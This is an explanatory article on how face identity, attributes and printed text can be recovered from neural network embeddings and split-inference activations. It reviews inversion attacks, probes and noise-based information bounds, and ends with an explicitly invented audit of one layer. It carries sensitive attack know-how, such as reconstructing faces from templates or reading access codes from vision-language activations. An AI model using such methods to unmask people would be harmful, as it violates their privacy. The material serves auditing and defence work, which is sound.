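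A reconstruction does not have to look realistic to match the right person. The *GMoE-FTI* comparison included DSCasConv, an older decoder whose output Han and colleagues describe as blurry around the edge of the face. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, its reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings of LFW images matched a different photograph of the same person 98.36% of the time, although ArcFace also did the matching. The methods with realistic generators scored between 57% and 70%.

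A match from a face recogniser also can't confirm any other feature of the picture. Han and colleagues inverted embeddings of people wearing makeup and report that 85.1% of the reconstructions matched, compared with 91.5% for people without it. These rates measure whether the person is still recognisable, not whether the reconstruction shows the makeup correctly. Inverting photographs of the same person with and without makeup would test that, just as recolouring the apple tested whether AlexNet kept colour.

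### Other attributes in face templates

Hair and glasses in a reconstruction may well come from the embedding, even though they are of little use for recognising a face. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings. They tested it on people not in its training data and used balanced accuracy, on which guessing a yes-or-no attribute scores 50% however rare the attribute is.

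They called an attribute easily predictable if this accuracy was above 90%, and predictable if it passed 90% only on the half of the predictions the classifier was most confident about. Of the attributes, 39 were easily predictable, 35 were predictable and 39 were neither. The table gives some of the results for CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs.

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
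|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Wearing a hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Grey hair | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| Wearing lipstick | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

Terhörst and colleagues were surprised that temporary attributes such as hats were easier to predict than face shape, which recognition would seem to need. The labels may partly explain this, because people agree more about hats than about which faces are oval. The result also shows why a reconstruction's match with the original photograph is weak evidence of identity. If the embedding records glasses and grey hair, the reconstruction can copy both, which improves the match.

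The total of 74 predictable attributes needs careful interpretation because it combines results for the 40 CelebA labels and the 73 LFW labels, counting eyeglasses and several others twice. An attribute could also qualify if it was predictable from FaceNet alone. For LFW, lipstick was predictable with 98.5% accuracy from FaceNet but only 75.9% from ArcFace. The LFW test was also made easier by leaving out photographs with doubtful labels.

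Some of the predictions may also be indirect. Hardly any of the men in CelebA wear lipstick, so a classifier that detected only sex would predict lipstick fairly well. Testing the lipstick prediction among women alone would show how much information the embedding contains about lipstick itself. Terhörst and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about the attributes the classifier failed to predict.

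### Model inversion looks for the training set

The security literature also has many reconstructed faces that don't come from anyone's embedding. In model inversion, the attacker has a classifier that can name a fixed set of people and wants to find out what one of them looks like. The attacker knows only the person's label, y, and searches for the generator input w that minimises

−log P(y | G(w)) + λL(w)

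where G(w) is the generated face, P is the probability that the classifier gives to the label, and L penalises unlikely inputs. This is activation maximisation of a class score with a learned generator as the prior, so it uses no photograph's activations.

A successful attack would show that the classifier's weights retain something about the people in its training set. It wouldn't show how much of the identity in a new photograph survives at a given layer. (Some papers, including Wang and colleagues' *DiffMI*, also use "model inversion" for the reconstruction of faces from embeddings, so the name alone doesn't tell a reader which experiment took place.)

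### The reassessment of 27 attacks

Researchers usually score model inversion attacks with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target model. An attack counts as a success if this classifier gives the reconstruction the intended label. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that many of the reconstructions counted as successes don't look like the intended person.

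Gemini 2.0, a language model that accepts images, compared each reconstruction with four real photographs of the person and judged whether they showed the same individual. A false positive was a reconstruction that the second classifier accepted and Gemini rejected. The table gives four of the 27 set-ups, with the classifier under attack in brackets. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

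| Attack and private photographs | Accepted by second classifier | Accepted by Gemini | False positive rate | Accepted faces that Gemini rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub (ResNet18) | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% | 71% |
| PLGMI, CelebA (VGG16) | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 26% |
| LOMMA, CelebA (IR152) | 90.4% | 79.8% | 86.8% | 19% |
| KEDMI, CelebA, generator trained on other faces (VGG16) | 42.5% | 38.1% | 41.3% | 60% |

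The false positive rate is the share of the faces Gemini rejected that the second classifier accepts. PLGMI's rate of 99.5% means that the second classifier accepted nearly all of the 26% of its faces that Gemini rejected, not that almost all its successes were false. PPA had a lower false positive rate but a much larger share of false successes.

Ho and colleagues attribute the false positives to adversarial features, patterns that make a classifier give a label to an image that doesn't look like that class. Such patterns often transfer from one classifier to another, especially if both learned the same task from the same data. To test this, they compared the rejected reconstructions with randomly labelled photographs of strangers. In one set-up, the second classifier accepted 89.04% of the rejected reconstructions as the intended person and 0.94% of the strangers' photographs as the person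 on the label. In another, it accepted 97.55% of the reconstructions and none of the photographs.

The difference is far too large to be chance, and the second classifier clearly can't be trusted to judge these faces. But the difference doesn't fully establish the cause. A reconstruction that Gemini rejects may still partly resemble the person, with the right jaw and eyebrows but the wrong nose, while a random stranger would not be expected to. Photographs of lookalikes would be a better control than photographs of strangers. If the classifier rejected the lookalikes but accepted reconstructions that people find no more similar to the person, adversarial features would be the more likely explanation.

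Ho and colleagues also argue that false positives are mathematically equivalent to one type of adversarial example. By definition, both are images that the classifier accepts and an ideal judge would not, so the equivalence adds little evidence about what is in the pictures.

### How good a judge is Gemini?

Gemini did well on real FaceScrub photographs, accepting 93.84% of pairs that showed the same person and 4.41% of those that didn't. Reconstructions were harder for it to judge. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people had accepted, but also 22.88% of those they had rejected. The 85 discarded reconstructions were presumably the most difficult, so Gemini's error rate on all 300 could be higher.

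A second comparison with human judgments gave a false positive rate of 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the standard method. The standard method is still much worse by this measure, but its rate is well below most of those that Ho and colleagues obtained with Gemini as the reference.

Correcting Gemini's results for its mistakes requires a separate sample of human judgments for each set-up, because its error rate varies between set-ups. A false accept rate of 22.88% would reduce the PPA attack's success rate from 28.4% to about 8%, but that rate can't apply everywhere. In one attack that used a generator trained on painted portraits, Gemini accepted only 1.56% of the faces, so its false accept rate there must have been far below 22.88%.

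The wording of the question also affected the success rate. Across three phrasings, the mean was 29.19%, with a standard deviation of 3.21 percentage points. This variation is small compared with the 63-point gap for the PPA attack, but it could change the ranking of two methods with similar rates. The case against the standard scoring is strong, but the success rates under the new scoring are still approximate.

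### Do other recognisers solve the problem?

One could reply that template inversion already guards against this by using recognisers other than the target. Wang and colleagues include this test in their method and count a face that matches only on the target as a failure. Their recognisers compare embeddings of people who were not in the training data, whereas the second classifier in model inversion was trained on the same photographs and labels as the target.

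Their own results partly support the reply. When they continued the search after similarity in the target recogniser had passed about 0.98, the target's score still rose slightly but the match in another recogniser got worse, so the second recogniser was detecting at least some of the overfitting. FaceNet also accepted 98.56% of the reconstructions from its own embeddings as matches for other LFW photographs of the same person, while the other three recognisers accepted only between 59.92% and 73.31%.

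People could recognise many of the faces too. Ten participants saw reconstructions from PartialFace embeddings and chose which of three people each one showed. On LFW, they were right 80.5% of the time, against 33% for guessing, even though the two wrong options were picked to look somewhat like the right person. The study was small, but adversarial features that only a network responds to can't explain this result.

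Han and colleagues' results show how the safeguard can fail. They used MAP2V, an earlier method, to invert embeddings from MinusFace, a recogniser designed to protect privacy. Of the four non-target recognisers, MobileFace accepted 68.0% of the reconstructions, while the others accepted 4.8%, 2.3% and 5.6%, about as many as when the generator received untranslated embeddings. Anyone who had used MobileFace alone would have reported a successful attack. MobileFace may share some weakness with the target or respond to a real feature that the others don't, but either way its acceptance rate doesn't show that the faces were recognisable.

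An impostor baseline made from random faces wouldn't have exposed matches caused by transferred adversarial features, because random faces haven't been optimised to match anyone and so contain no such features. In their LFW test against FaceNet targets, Wang and colleagues found that only 0.91% of random faces matched other photographs of the target person.

The reply is therefore sound if it relies on several recognisers that differ in design and training data, but weak if it relies on only one. An experimenter could test it directly by collecting optimised faces that people agree show the wrong person and counting how many each non-target recogniser accepts. If a recogniser accepts these faces about as rarely as it accepts real lookalikes, its matches are good evidence that the reconstruction shows the right person.

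## Judging a claim that a layer has lost identity or text

Designers of privacy protections often want to show that a layer no longer encodes who is in a photograph or what a document says. They usually try to reconstruct the input from the layer, report that the attempt failed, and conclude that the information is gone. A failed reconstruction alone can't establish that. The published cases often include other evidence, which in some cases contradicts the conclusion.

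### A gender classifier meant to forget the face

In *A Hybrid Deep Learning Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Mobile Analytics*, Osia, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2017) split a VGG-16 gender classifier between a phone and a server after one of its last three convolutional layers. The split is meant to let the server predict a person's gender without being able to identify them.

They compared plain splitting with three ways of altering the activations. The first, Siamese fine-tuning, retrains the network on pairs of photographs with the loss

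d² if the genders match, and max(0, m − d)² if they differ

where d is the distance between the two sets of activations and m is a chosen margin. This pulls all the men towards one point and all the women towards another. The second projects the activations onto a few directions, leaving only four numbers at Conv5-3, the deepest of the three layers. The third adds random noise. The strongest treatment combines all three. Before the noise, the first two together lowered gender accuracy at Conv5-3 only from 94.0% to 93.3%.

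Osia and colleagues fine-tuned Dosovitskiy and Brox's AlexNet decoder on each kind of activation to see what the server could recover. Plain splitting left the faces mostly recoverable. Siamese fine-tuning distorted the person's identity, and the combined treatment made people hardest to recognise, though every reconstruction still showed the right gender. In the caption, they present these pictures as "proving" that the combined treatment protects privacy best.

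The comparison is much better evidence than one blurred picture. The decoder recovered faces from the unaltered layer, and Osia and colleagues retrained it after each alteration, so the alterations did make faces harder to recover with this decoder. But the researchers judged the pictures by eye, and fine-tuning may only have shrunk the differences between people to a size that the decoder didn't learn to amplify.

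They also trained a probe by freezing the first part of the network and training new later layers to identify 100 celebrities. After Siamese fine-tuning, the probe was right 2.3% of the time from Conv5-3, compared with 1% for a blind guess if all 100 people are equally common.

A better comparison is with a guess that uses the person's gender, which the layer has to keep. Guessing at random among people of the correct gender is right 2% of the time, whatever the mix of men and women, or about 1.9% with the network's 93.5% gender accuracy. The probe's 2.3% accuracy therefore suggests that it learned little about identity beyond gender.

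This supports the privacy claim better than the pictures do, but it comes from one probe and counts only that probe's first guess. Osia and colleagues warn that the right person may be among the most likely candidates even when accuracy is low. The result also comes from the retrained network. With an ordinary gender classifier, they found that the faces were mostly recoverable, which is evidence against the claim for that network.

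A gender classifier can't remove all information about identity, because knowing who someone is normally tells you their gender. A useful test is therefore whether the layer contains any information about identity beyond gender.

### Attacks have improved since then

Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, recovered recognisable images from a ResNet-50's activations after 42 convolutional layers, without using any real photographs for training. They worked one block of layers at a time, training a small network to undo each block and adjusting it to work with the inverses they had already built. They trained on 10,000 synthetic images, which they optimised until the averages and variances of the images' activations matched those stored in the ResNet-50.

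On another classifier, RepVGG-A0, their reconstructions had a PSNR of 18.8. Five earlier methods scored between 9.1 and 10.9 under the same conditions, which is not far above a plain grey picture, which scores at least 6. Some of those methods normally use real photographs, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. Still, someone who had tried only those five could have concluded that the network discards nearly everything.

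The same mistake is possible with Dong and colleagues' own results. Reconstruction quality fell sharply over RepVGG's last two layers, and only the main colour was discernible in reconstructions from the final class scores. They infer that the network rapidly filters out information irrelevant to the class. But Teterwak and colleagues, using a stronger decoder trained on real photographs, recovered colour, texture and background from a ResNet-152's class scores. The networks differ, so this doesn't settle what RepVGG's scores contain, but the attack is at least as likely as lost information to have caused the poor pictures.

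Later attacks use better image priors. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, searched the inputs of a face generator and then its internal activations, block by block. They report much better results than earlier attacks, particularly on deeper networks. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) introduced an attack that reconstructs the image in a single pass without access to the network's weights. *DecoyFace* (2026) concludes from this line of work that intermediate activations in split face recognition are enough to recover identifiable faces.

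That conclusion doesn't carry over to a gender classifier retrained to remove identity, because face recognisers are trained to keep it. Still, given the newer attacks, a failed attack from 2017 is weak evidence about what an attacker could recover today.

An attacker can also adapt to a known defence by passing public photographs through the defended layers and training a new decoder on the results. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) argue in *Crafter* that defences trained against a simulated attacker fail because the real attacker can keep training after the defence is fixed.

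Their own defence changes the activations slightly so that inverting them gives an average-looking face, and it withstood the adaptive attacks they tried. It also shows why a generic face is poor evidence that a layer has lost identity. The method keeps the altered activations close to the originals so that the server's task still works, yet the attack returns someone else's face.

### Four general-purpose encoders

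Many companies use general image encoders to find duplicate or manipulated pictures and want to know whether the embeddings identify people. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Measurement to Mitigation* with CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, an encoder made for detecting copied images. They work at Persona, an identity-verification company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

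George and colleagues tried four template inversion attacks. The table gives the range for three of them and omits DiffMI, which almost never succeeded on these encoders. The researchers trained the probes on 320 people to accept pairs of photographs that showed the same person, and tested them on 80 others. The ranges cover 1, 4 or 16 training photographs per person, at a nominal false accept rate of 1 in 10,000.

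| Encoder | Inversion success | Same-person pairs accepted by linear probe (CelebA) | Same-person pairs accepted by nonlinear probe (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5% to 7% | 16.4% to 19.8% | 18.3% to 26.9% |
| DINOv2 | 1% to 7% | 4.5% to 5.7% | 1.4% to 3.8% |
| DINOv3 | 1% to 8.5% | 4.5% to 6.8% | 2.2% to 5.9% |
| SSCD | 1% to 9% | 6.6% to 9.8% | 2.4% to 5.8% |
| ArcFace (a face recogniser) | 67% to 100% | 93.7% to 94.0% | 90.9% to 92.8% |

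The gap between ArcFace and the others is large and consistent, so general encoders do make identity much harder to recover. But the inversion results alone would have been misleading about CLIP. The attacks hardly ever produced a matching face from its embeddings, yet a simple linear probe on those embeddings matched up to a fifth of the true pairs.

The few successful matches may be due to chance. George and colleagues set the matching thresholds where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. That is lenient, so random faces might also match a few per cent of the time. An impostor baseline, which measures how often faces of different people match, would show whether 5% is better than chance.

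One of the attacks was also poorly suited to these encoders. It compares the target embedding with those of 99 fixed faces, uses the 99 similarities to estimate an ArcFace embedding, and decodes that estimate. George and colleagues kept the decoder built for ArcFace when they attacked CLIP. CLIP's similarities don't follow ArcFace's, so the attack was likely to fail however much information CLIP's embedding contained. They retrained another attack, Vec2Face, for each encoder, so its failures are more informative.

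The CelebA test behind the probe figures had only about 6,400 pairs of different people. A single false accept gives a rate of 1.6 in 10,000, so the test can't measure a rate of 1 in 10,000. Even with no false accepts, the true rate could be nearly 5 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and higher still because many pairs share a person. The figures also seem unstable, since another table in the same paper gives 7.3% for CLIP in what appears to be the same setting as the 19.8%.

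These problems affect the exact figures more than the main finding. Even if the actual false accept rate were as high as 1%, accepting 16% of the true pairs would still be far better than chance. A more serious problem is that the probe may not have recognised faces. Two photographs of a celebrity may share a hairstyle, an outfit or a background, and the audit's tests showed that the surroundings can outweigh the face in these encoders. Testing the probe on pairs with different surroundings would show how much it relies on the face.

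George and colleagues then tried to remove identity by projecting out up to 256 directions of the embedding, chosen from the average embeddings of known people. They describe the remaining linear access as near chance, but for CLIP on CelebA the linear probe still accepted 11.9% to 15.4% of true pairs, compared with only 0.5% to 1.8% for the nonlinear probe.

The linear probe shows that the projection fell short of the near-perfect result that the nonlinear probe alone would have suggested. George and colleagues are more careful about inversion, and say that negative results "are not proofs of privacy".

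### Access codes in vision-language models

Text is easier to test than identity, because a code is either right or wrong. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (Zhou, Wu and Jiang, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Most of these models pass the picture through an image encoder and give the resulting vectors to a language model. Encoder-free models pass patches of the picture to the language model almost directly.

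Zhou and colleagues printed random five-character codes on synthetic pages and trained decoders to reconstruct the pages from each model's vectors. They then used a second network to try to read the code in each reconstruction. In the larger of two experiments, they trained on 192 pages and tested on 48 new ones.

| Model | Image encoder | Whole codes recovered | Characters recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
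| Fuyu | No | 46 of 48 | 99.2% |
| Gemma4 | No | 42 of 48 | 96.3% |
| InternVL | Yes | 0 of 48 | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0 of 48 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 0 of 48 | 4.6% |

In the smaller experiment, which used 96 training pages, they also recovered none of the 24 codes from InternVL or Qwen3-VL. They conclude that the encoder acts as a privacy boundary, keeping enough information to locate the text but not enough to read it.

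The single-character column contradicts this for InternVL. If the codes use 36 letters and digits, random guessing would get about 3% of the 240 characters right, or about 7. The attack got 67 right, or 28%. At that rate, if the errors were independent, all five characters of a code would be right only about once in 590 codes, so a score of 0 out of 48 whole codes is expected even though the attack recovered some information about the text.

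With more training, the decoder might have recovered more. Character accuracy for InternVL was only 18% to 21% with 96 training pages. The rise to 28% may not be entirely due to training, because the test pages also changed between the experiments, but there is no sign that the decoder had reached a limit. Other researchers have used far more training images to recover detailed pictures from the patch grids of image encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2.

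Another result shows that the decoder missed information. In a separate test on photographs of power lines, Zhou and colleagues inverted Qwen3-VL's activations before and after its pooling step, which merges neighbouring patches. They scored each reconstruction by how well its outlines correlated with those in the photograph. After pooling, the score was 0.021, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the positions of the patches. Before pooling, it was 0.001 with or without shuffling.

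Pooling can't add information about the photograph, so if the small signal after pooling is real, the decoder failed to extract it from the earlier activations. The decoder's score before pooling was the same as with shuffled patches. An undertrained decoder would give that result too, so it doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' argument that the decoder was not undertrained.

Zhou and colleagues report no test of whether Qwen3-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-1.5 can read the codes, which would be the most informative test. The language model in each system is a decoder that its developers have already trained on enormous numbers of pictures and documents. If Qwen3-VL can give the correct code for page after page of the test set, at the same resolution, and its language model receives the picture only through the activations that Zhou and colleagues attacked, then those activations contain the code.

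This would also matter in practice, because all three models are publicly available and an attacker who stole the activations could give them to the model and ask for the text on the page. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker without the model's weights, but that assumption doesn't change what the activations contain.

If the language model can't read the text from the codes, the evidence that the layer has lost it is stronger but not conclusive, because the model may not have learned to use faint details that a dedicated probe could find. The next step would be to train a probe to predict each character directly from the activations, which is easier than reconstructing a legible page.

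Zhou and colleagues' tests on Gemma4 give better evidence of what helped their attack succeed. After they reduced the numbers per patch from 3,840 to 1,152, 16 of 24 codes were still readable. When they averaged neighbouring patches instead, none were, even when the activations contained more numbers in total. Because the model and pages were the same, this is good evidence that a fine grid of patches makes codes easier to reconstruct. It doesn't show that the averaged activations lack the codes, for the same reasons as with InternVL.

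### Two birds that look alike in the reconstruction

Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, compared reconstructions and probes on the same activations. The indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak are both blue birds, but the grosbeak has a chestnut patch on its wing. The patch becomes harder to see in reconstructions from later blocks of a ResNet-50, so a viewer might conclude that the network has discarded the difference.

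Furutanpey and Bunte trained one set of classifiers on the activations and another on the reconstructions, then tested both on 30 photographs of each species. The table gives the average of two training runs. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Block | From the activations | From the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| 14 | 95.8% | 85.8% |
| 15 | 93.3% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 82.5% |

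The difference between the species was still clearly present in the last block. The gap between the columns suggests that the decoder dropped some of the evidence of that difference. With 60 photographs, the gap at block 16 is only six or seven birds, so its size is uncertain, but the activations gave the better result at every block.

Even the reconstructions contained more than was easy to see. A classifier identified the species in 82.5% of those from block 16, although the chestnut patch had largely faded in them. Evidence can therefore be lost when the decoder turns activations into a picture, and again when a person looks at the picture. Judging by eye, as Osia and colleagues did, is vulnerable to both losses.

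The decoder had been trained on ordinary photographs to minimise squared error, and a small wing patch contributes little to that error. The details that distinguish two similar faces may also occupy few pixels, so a decoder can omit them with almost no increase in error.

### Attacks and probes that make absence more credible

A failed attack is more informative if a similar one succeeds where the content is known to be present. Osia and colleagues had such a comparison in the plain splitting. An auditor should then train the attack afresh on the altered layer, using enough data that adding more no longer helps, and try several types of attack. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) notes that trained decoders generally reconstruct images from split networks better than optimisation does, so an audit that uses only optimisation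 probably omits the stronger attack.

The small number of attempts also limits the claim. Failing on all 48 codes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attack that succeeds 6% of the time, which would be a serious leak for a company that processes a million documents.

Probes also need to be retrained on the activations they are used to test. Furutanpey and Bunte showed this with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 20 broad classes, each divided into five narrow ones. They trained a network on the broad classes, then trained a compressor for its early activations to preserve only the 20 broad class scores. A classifier for the narrow classes, trained before compression, was right 40.9% of the time on the compressed activations. Retraining it on those activations raised this to 60.3%. The first score was lower because the classifier had not been trained on compressed activations.

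They also trained a classifier to predict the narrow class from the original network's 20 broad scores alone. It was right about 44% of the time. Knowing the broad class perfectly would give only 20% accuracy, so the scores contained finer distinctions that nobody had trained the network to make. A gender classifier could retain information about identity in the same way.

### Noise and proven limits

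An upper limit on the information in a layer has to come from how its activations were produced, and adding noise is one way to set such a limit.

Siamese fine-tuning pulls the activations of people of the same gender together. Suppose an activation is +1 for men and −1 for women, plus a small part that depends on the person and has a standard deviation of 0.01. Without noise, an attacker can subtract the +1 or −1 and multiply the remaining personal part by 100. If the phone adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before sending the activation, the server can still tell +1 from −1 almost every time, but the personal part is ten times smaller than the noise.

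For activations with variances s₁², s₂² and so on, and independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the information I that the noisy activations contain about the photograph satisfies

I ≤ ½ log₂(1 + s₁²/σ²) + ½ log₂(1 + s₂²/σ²) + …

In the example, the personal part has a variance of 0.0001 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, so once the gender is known, the activation contains at most 0.007 bits of information about the person. This limit holds for every decoder and probe, including future ones.

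The combined treatment that Osia and colleagues tested could support such a limit because it sends four numbers with Gaussian noise. If the noise had the same variance as each number, the four numbers together could contain at most 2 bits about the photograph, whereas naming one of 100 people takes 6.64 bits. Even with that limit, an attacker could in the worst case name the right person in about 45% of photographs, because the limit applies to the average and the information may be concentrated in the most likely candidate.

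Osia and colleagues used the noisy activations and the known distribution of the noise to calculate how likely each person was to be the one in the photograph, then recorded the rank of the correct person. This measure comes closer to a proof than their pictures do, because if the photograph is drawn at random from their dataset, no attacker can rank the candidates better on average. Adding noise increased privacy by this measure, and Siamese fine-tuning let them add more noise for the same loss of gender accuracy.

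The average rank can hide individual failures, though. If an attacker correctly identifies the person in a fifth of the photographs and can only guess on the rest, the average rank among 100 people is about 41, compared with 50.5 for guessing on every photograph. A claim about privacy should also state how often the right person ranks first.

Adding noise to a layer offers little assurance that identity or text is lost unless one calculates how much information can remain. Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to Gemma4's activations, with a standard deviation one tenth that of the activations, and retrained the attack. It still recovered 18 of 24 codes, compared with 21 without noise. This is unsurprising because, by the formula, each activation can still contain 3.3 bits. The limit for about a million activations is therefore about 3.4 million bits, while a code of five letters and digits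 needs only 26 bits. Dong and colleagues found that images were still clearly recognisable even with enough noise to reduce the classifier's accuracy by about 20%.

The limit also depends on how the system uses the noise. If the phone sends 100 versions of the same activation, each with fresh noise, the attacker can average them. In the example with men and women, this reduces the noise to the size of the personal part and raises the limit from 0.007 to 0.5 bits. The assumed variances also have to hold for the people who use the system. Clipping every activation to a fixed range before adding noise keeps an unusual face from exceeding the assumed variance.

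Sending fewer bits gives another limit, which avoids noise altogether. Furutanpey and Bunte prove that

I(U; M | T) ≤ r − R(T)

Here M is the message, r is its average length in bits, T is what the receiver is supposed to learn, and U is anything else about the image, such as the person's identity. R(T) is the smallest number of bits that could convey T with the accuracy achieved. The left side is the information about U that remains once T is known.

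If men and women are equally common and the phone sends only its gender prediction, as one bit, r and R(T) are both 1. The message then contains nothing about identity beyond that prediction. If the phone sends a byte instead, the limit is 7 bits, enough to identify one person among 100. Furutanpey and Bunte don't calculate this limit for their image codes. For a layer that sends thousands of numbers, it would usually be far too high to support a claim that the layer has lost identity or text.

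## A worked audit of one layer

The case and figures in this section are invented. A firm's app estimates a user's age group from a photograph. The phone runs the first layers of the classifier and sends one layer's activations to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The firm says these activations don't reveal who is in the photograph, and hires an auditor to check.

### Writing down the claim

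The firm's claim that identity is absent can't be literally true, because the age group itself narrows down who is in the photograph. The auditor therefore writes down a narrower claim, that the activations contain nothing that distinguishes two people of the same age group and sex. A single method that reliably distinguishes such people better than chance would refute this.

The layer could encode identity even if, as the firm may object, an age classifier has no use for it, so the classifier's purpose is no reason to skip the test. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) reports that a network trained only to classify gender also learned to recognise individuals, and concludes that this breaks privacy protections that rely on splitting a network.

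### Choosing people and methods

The auditor recruits 1,400 volunteers and photographs each of them on two days, in different clothes and against different backgrounds. The auditor trains the attacks on photographs of 1,000 volunteers, tunes the settings on another 200, and tests on the last 200. If both photographs of a person were taken on the same day, they might match because the same collar or lamp appears in each.

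George and colleagues used a test that can help when only existing photographs are available. They compared each photograph with two others, one of the same person in a different setting and one of the same setting with someone else's face swapped in. If the swapped picture is closer to the original in the encoder's representation, the encoder is responding mainly to the setting.

The auditor picks two inversion methods that tend to fail for different reasons. One searches the inputs of a face generator and can get stuck at a poor solution. The other is a diffusion sampler trained on the activations, and it can ignore part of them. The probe is a small network that turns a photograph's activations into a short vector. It is trained to give similar vectors for photographs of the same person.

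Counting a person as recovered if either inversion method succeeds would give each person two chances to be recovered by luck. To avoid this, the auditor runs both methods on the 200 tuning people, finds that the sampler does better, and commits to using its count as the main result. The other method's count goes in the appendix.

### Fixing the threshold and the controls

A reconstruction counts as a match if a face recogniser that was not used to make it rates it as similar enough to the photograph of the same person taken on the other day. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, show why the recogniser has to be separate. They reran a published method for reconstructing imagined pictures from brain scans, using only the CLIP features that it decodes. The results looked substantially different from the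 targets. Yet when the reconstructions were also scored with CLIP features, the right target was identified from a pair about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With pixel correlation as the score, accuracy fell to near chance.

The auditor uses the tuning people to set one threshold for the recogniser and one for the probe, so that each accepts 1% of pairs of different people. The auditor counts only pairs in which both people have the same sex and age group. With four age groups, the 200 people form eight groups of 25, which gives 2,400 such pairs, and each threshold accepts 24 of them.

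With random pairs, an overall rate of 1% could mean about 4% within an age group, so a probe that detected only age could have matched about 8 of the 200 test people.

The auditor also settles the remaining rules:

- The sampler makes one picture per person.
- The control uses the same sampler and random seeds, with each unit's values shuffled among people of the same age group and sex.
- The shuffled activations go through exactly the same scoring as the real ones.

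All of this is written down before anyone sees a picture of a test person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies biometric logins, similarly requires the threshold to stay fixed during testing (*FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, 2023). Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that researchers who can adjust the criteria after seeing the outputs can no longer measure how often an uninformative input would have passed.

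### Reading the first results

The table shows how many of the 200 test people each method found a match for, before and after the firm made a privacy fix in response to the first audit.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructions from the person's own activations | 18 (9%) | 2 (1%) |
| Reconstructions from shuffled activations | 3 (1.5%) | 2 (1%) |
| Probe | 62 (31%) | 9 (4.5%) |
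| Expected by accident at a 1% false accept rate | 2 | 2 |

Before the fix, the real activations gave 18 matches and the shuffled ones gave 3, a difference of 15, or 7.5% of the test people. If the real activations were no better than shuffled ones, each of the 21 matches would be equally likely to come from either run, and a split at least this favourable to the real activations would happen in about one audit in 1,300. The activations therefore contain identity information, and the firm's claim is false.

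The probe found about 60 more matches than the 2 expected by chance, roughly four times the excess found from the reconstructions. Someone who had looked only at the reconstructions would have found the leak but greatly underestimated its size.

Neither count shows that the server could reliably identify a user. Given a list of 1,000 people of the user's age group and sex, the probe would accept about 10 strangers, and it would accept the user only 31% of the time. The counts also don't show whether the classifier uses identity to estimate age.

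### After the privacy fix

The firm retrains the phone's layers so that the activations of people in the same age group differ less. The auditor then retrains the sampler and the probe on the new activations and sets the thresholds again using the people in the tuning set.

The reconstructions now match for 2 people, the same number as with shuffled activations and as expected by chance. The fix is a complete success if judged by the pictures. Published work sometimes judges defences this way. *InfoDecom* (2025), which proposes a defence for split networks, measures privacy by the reconstructions' pixel error and how similar they look to the originals. The invented fix would probably do well on both measures.

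But the probe still finds a match for 9 people. At an accidental rate of exactly 1%, nine or more matches would happen in about one audit in 4,700. At 2%, they would happen in about one in 50, so the strength of this result depends on whether the threshold holds the accidental rate to 1% on new people. The auditor can check by running the probe on the 2,400 pairs of different people in the test group. If it accepts about 24, the 1% rate holds.

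That check also has some uncertainty, since one unusual face can cause several false accepts. The FIDO Alliance accounts for this by redrawing the test people at random, with replacement, at least 1,000 times and recalculating the false accept rate each time. The spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on which people were in the test.

If the 1% rate holds, the firm's claim is still false, although the fix helped a lot. The probe correctly matched about 7 more people than accidental matches would explain, down from about 60 before the fix. The firm could truthfully say that, at a false accept rate of 1%, the auditor's probe linked two photographs of the same person 4.5% of the time, down from 31%.

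Even with an average of 4.5%, the probe could recognise a few people nearly every time. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) found a similar problem with a different attack, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. None of the five defences in the study effectively protected the most vulnerable records once the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. In the invented case, the auditor could photograph the nine people again. The two or so accidental matches would probably disappear, and anyone who kept matching would be exposed however low the average was.

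A stronger probe might also find more than nine. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) used distillation to test face recognition systems designed to protect privacy. It trained a student network on the protected data to reproduce the embeddings that a teacher network produced from the original photographs. This approach uses everything the teacher has learned about faces, whereas the auditor's probe was trained on only 1,000 people.

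### Reporting zero successes

Suppose a method fails in all of n independent trials. Its true success rate could still be above zero, and the highest rate p that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At this rate, n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and also uses it in reverse to calculate how many patients a trial needs.

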